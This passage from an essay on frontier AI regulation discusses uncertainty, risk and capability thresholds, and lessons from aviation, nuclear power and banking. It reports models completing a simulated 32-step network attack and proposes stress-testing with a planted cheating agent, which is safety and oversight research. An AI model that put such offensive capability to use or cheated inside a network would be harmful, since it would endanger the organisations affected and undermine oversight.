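All of these calculations need probabilities, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that for frontier AI there may be none to use. They distinguish Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely each one is, from "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell add that people tend to assume the worst thing that has ever happened is the worst that could happen.

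In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would save 1,000 lives through better medicine but might also cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The release breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If careful experts give estimates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the expected result ranges from a net 9,000 lives lost to a net 990 saved, so the regulator cannot use the benefit-risk calculation to decide whether to allow the release.

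One reply is that regulators already make decisions under uncertainty. The FDA accepts that some uncertainty is inevitable, for instance about how often a rare side effect occurs or whether a drug keeps working for years. Similarly, Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible. They warn that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that regulators should also consider how people would respond to a crisis.

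Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In 1906, the US government gained the power to remove drugs from the market. It began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, both times after a crisis.

The reply is convincing when the uncertainty is about ordinary harms, since a regulator can approve a product provisionally, watch it and correct the mistake. It is much weaker for catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. After such a disaster, a regulator might have no chance to correct its mistake.

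A regulator can still choose sensibly without settling on a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty, but note that the alternatives are largely untested for frontier AI.

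In the invented example, suppose that a restricted release would save only 600 lives but make a catastrophe 100 times less likely:

| Option | Expected lives saved if the open release has a 1 in 1,000 risk | If it has a 1 in a million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | −9,000 | 990 |
| Restricted release | 500 | about 600 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The restricted release does some good in both cases. An optimist would give up 390 expected lives by choosing it, while a pessimist would avoid a loss of 9,000. But restricting the release helps only with dangers somebody has thought of, and the regulator still has to believe the restrictions work.

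### Explicit limits for catastrophic risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Soon afterwards, Koessler and colleagues distinguished two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making such a weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

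Risk thresholds concern what people care about, but companies cannot yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it may tempt the company to produce a low estimate.

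*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety. Its definition of intolerable risk includes failures that cascade or happen simultaneously, so it covers harms that an average failure rate would hide.

Companies have been slow to state their risk tolerance in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it set no probability of such harm above which the company would stop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also argues that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" to a bioweapon maker is too vague to enforce consistently.

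Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still mostly use capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. They also warn about companies that measure only the risk a new model adds to what is already available. If each release adds 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks small, but after 20 releases the risk is almost seven times as high.

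Anterola and colleagues offer one of the more concrete proposals, based on a test in which an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Developers would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack within a fixed computing budget was clearly above zero. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

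This limit is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but it measures what a model can do rather than how much harm results. It makes sense as a trigger for more scrutiny, though a regulator would still need to weigh how useful the same skill is to people who repair security flaws.

### Aviation, nuclear power and banking

Other industries have more experience than drug regulators with failures that kill many people at once or spread through a system.

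| Harm from AI | Closest model | What a regulator could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that many systems share | Aviation | Designs in which no single failure causes a disaster |
| Rare accidents that kill bystanders | Nuclear power | Separate limits for the risk to one person and to large groups |
| Failures that spread between systems | Banking | Tests of how the whole system copes with a shock |
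| Deliberate misuse | Opioid regulation | Counting harm to people who never used the product |

In US aviation, equipment failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. Engineers can instead calculate the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

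The calculation is wrong if both systems run the same faulty software, because they will then fail together once in 100,000 hours. An agent that runs a pump overnight should therefore have a fixed dose limit that does not depend on AI, rather than a second copy of the agent checking the first. For shared flaws, this is better than the drug regulators' approach because it prevents the disaster without anyone having to observe how often it happens. The limit does not protect against an attacker who disables both systems.

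Nuclear regulation is a better model for handling risks to bystanders. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million a year. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill large groups.

AI needs a limit on mass death as well as a limit on the risk to each person, because its effects can be global. If everyone on Earth faced a separate 1 in a million risk of death each year, about 8,000 people would die annually on average. A 1 in a million annual chance of killing everyone would produce the same average and the same risk to each person, so distinguishing the two requires a limit on mass death.

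There is no agreed figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Nuclear engineers also have a far better understanding of how a reactor can fail than anyone has of a frontier model.

The AI Now Institute's experts thought that financial regulation might suit base models better than FDA methods do when failures can spread. Bank regulators run stress tests to check whether banks could survive a severe shock. An AI regulator could test whether hospitals would cope if their most widely used model suddenly failed, or plant a cheating agent in a company's network and see how far the cheating spread.

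Stress tests can miss a crisis if the scenarios are too mild. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators ran them before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. Bank regulators also have far more information about the firms they supervise. They collect hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

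The government sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation, while AI companies mostly choose their own limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and finds that no major jurisdiction has taken that step. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide. California's SB 53 instead penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, according to Anterola and colleagues, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.
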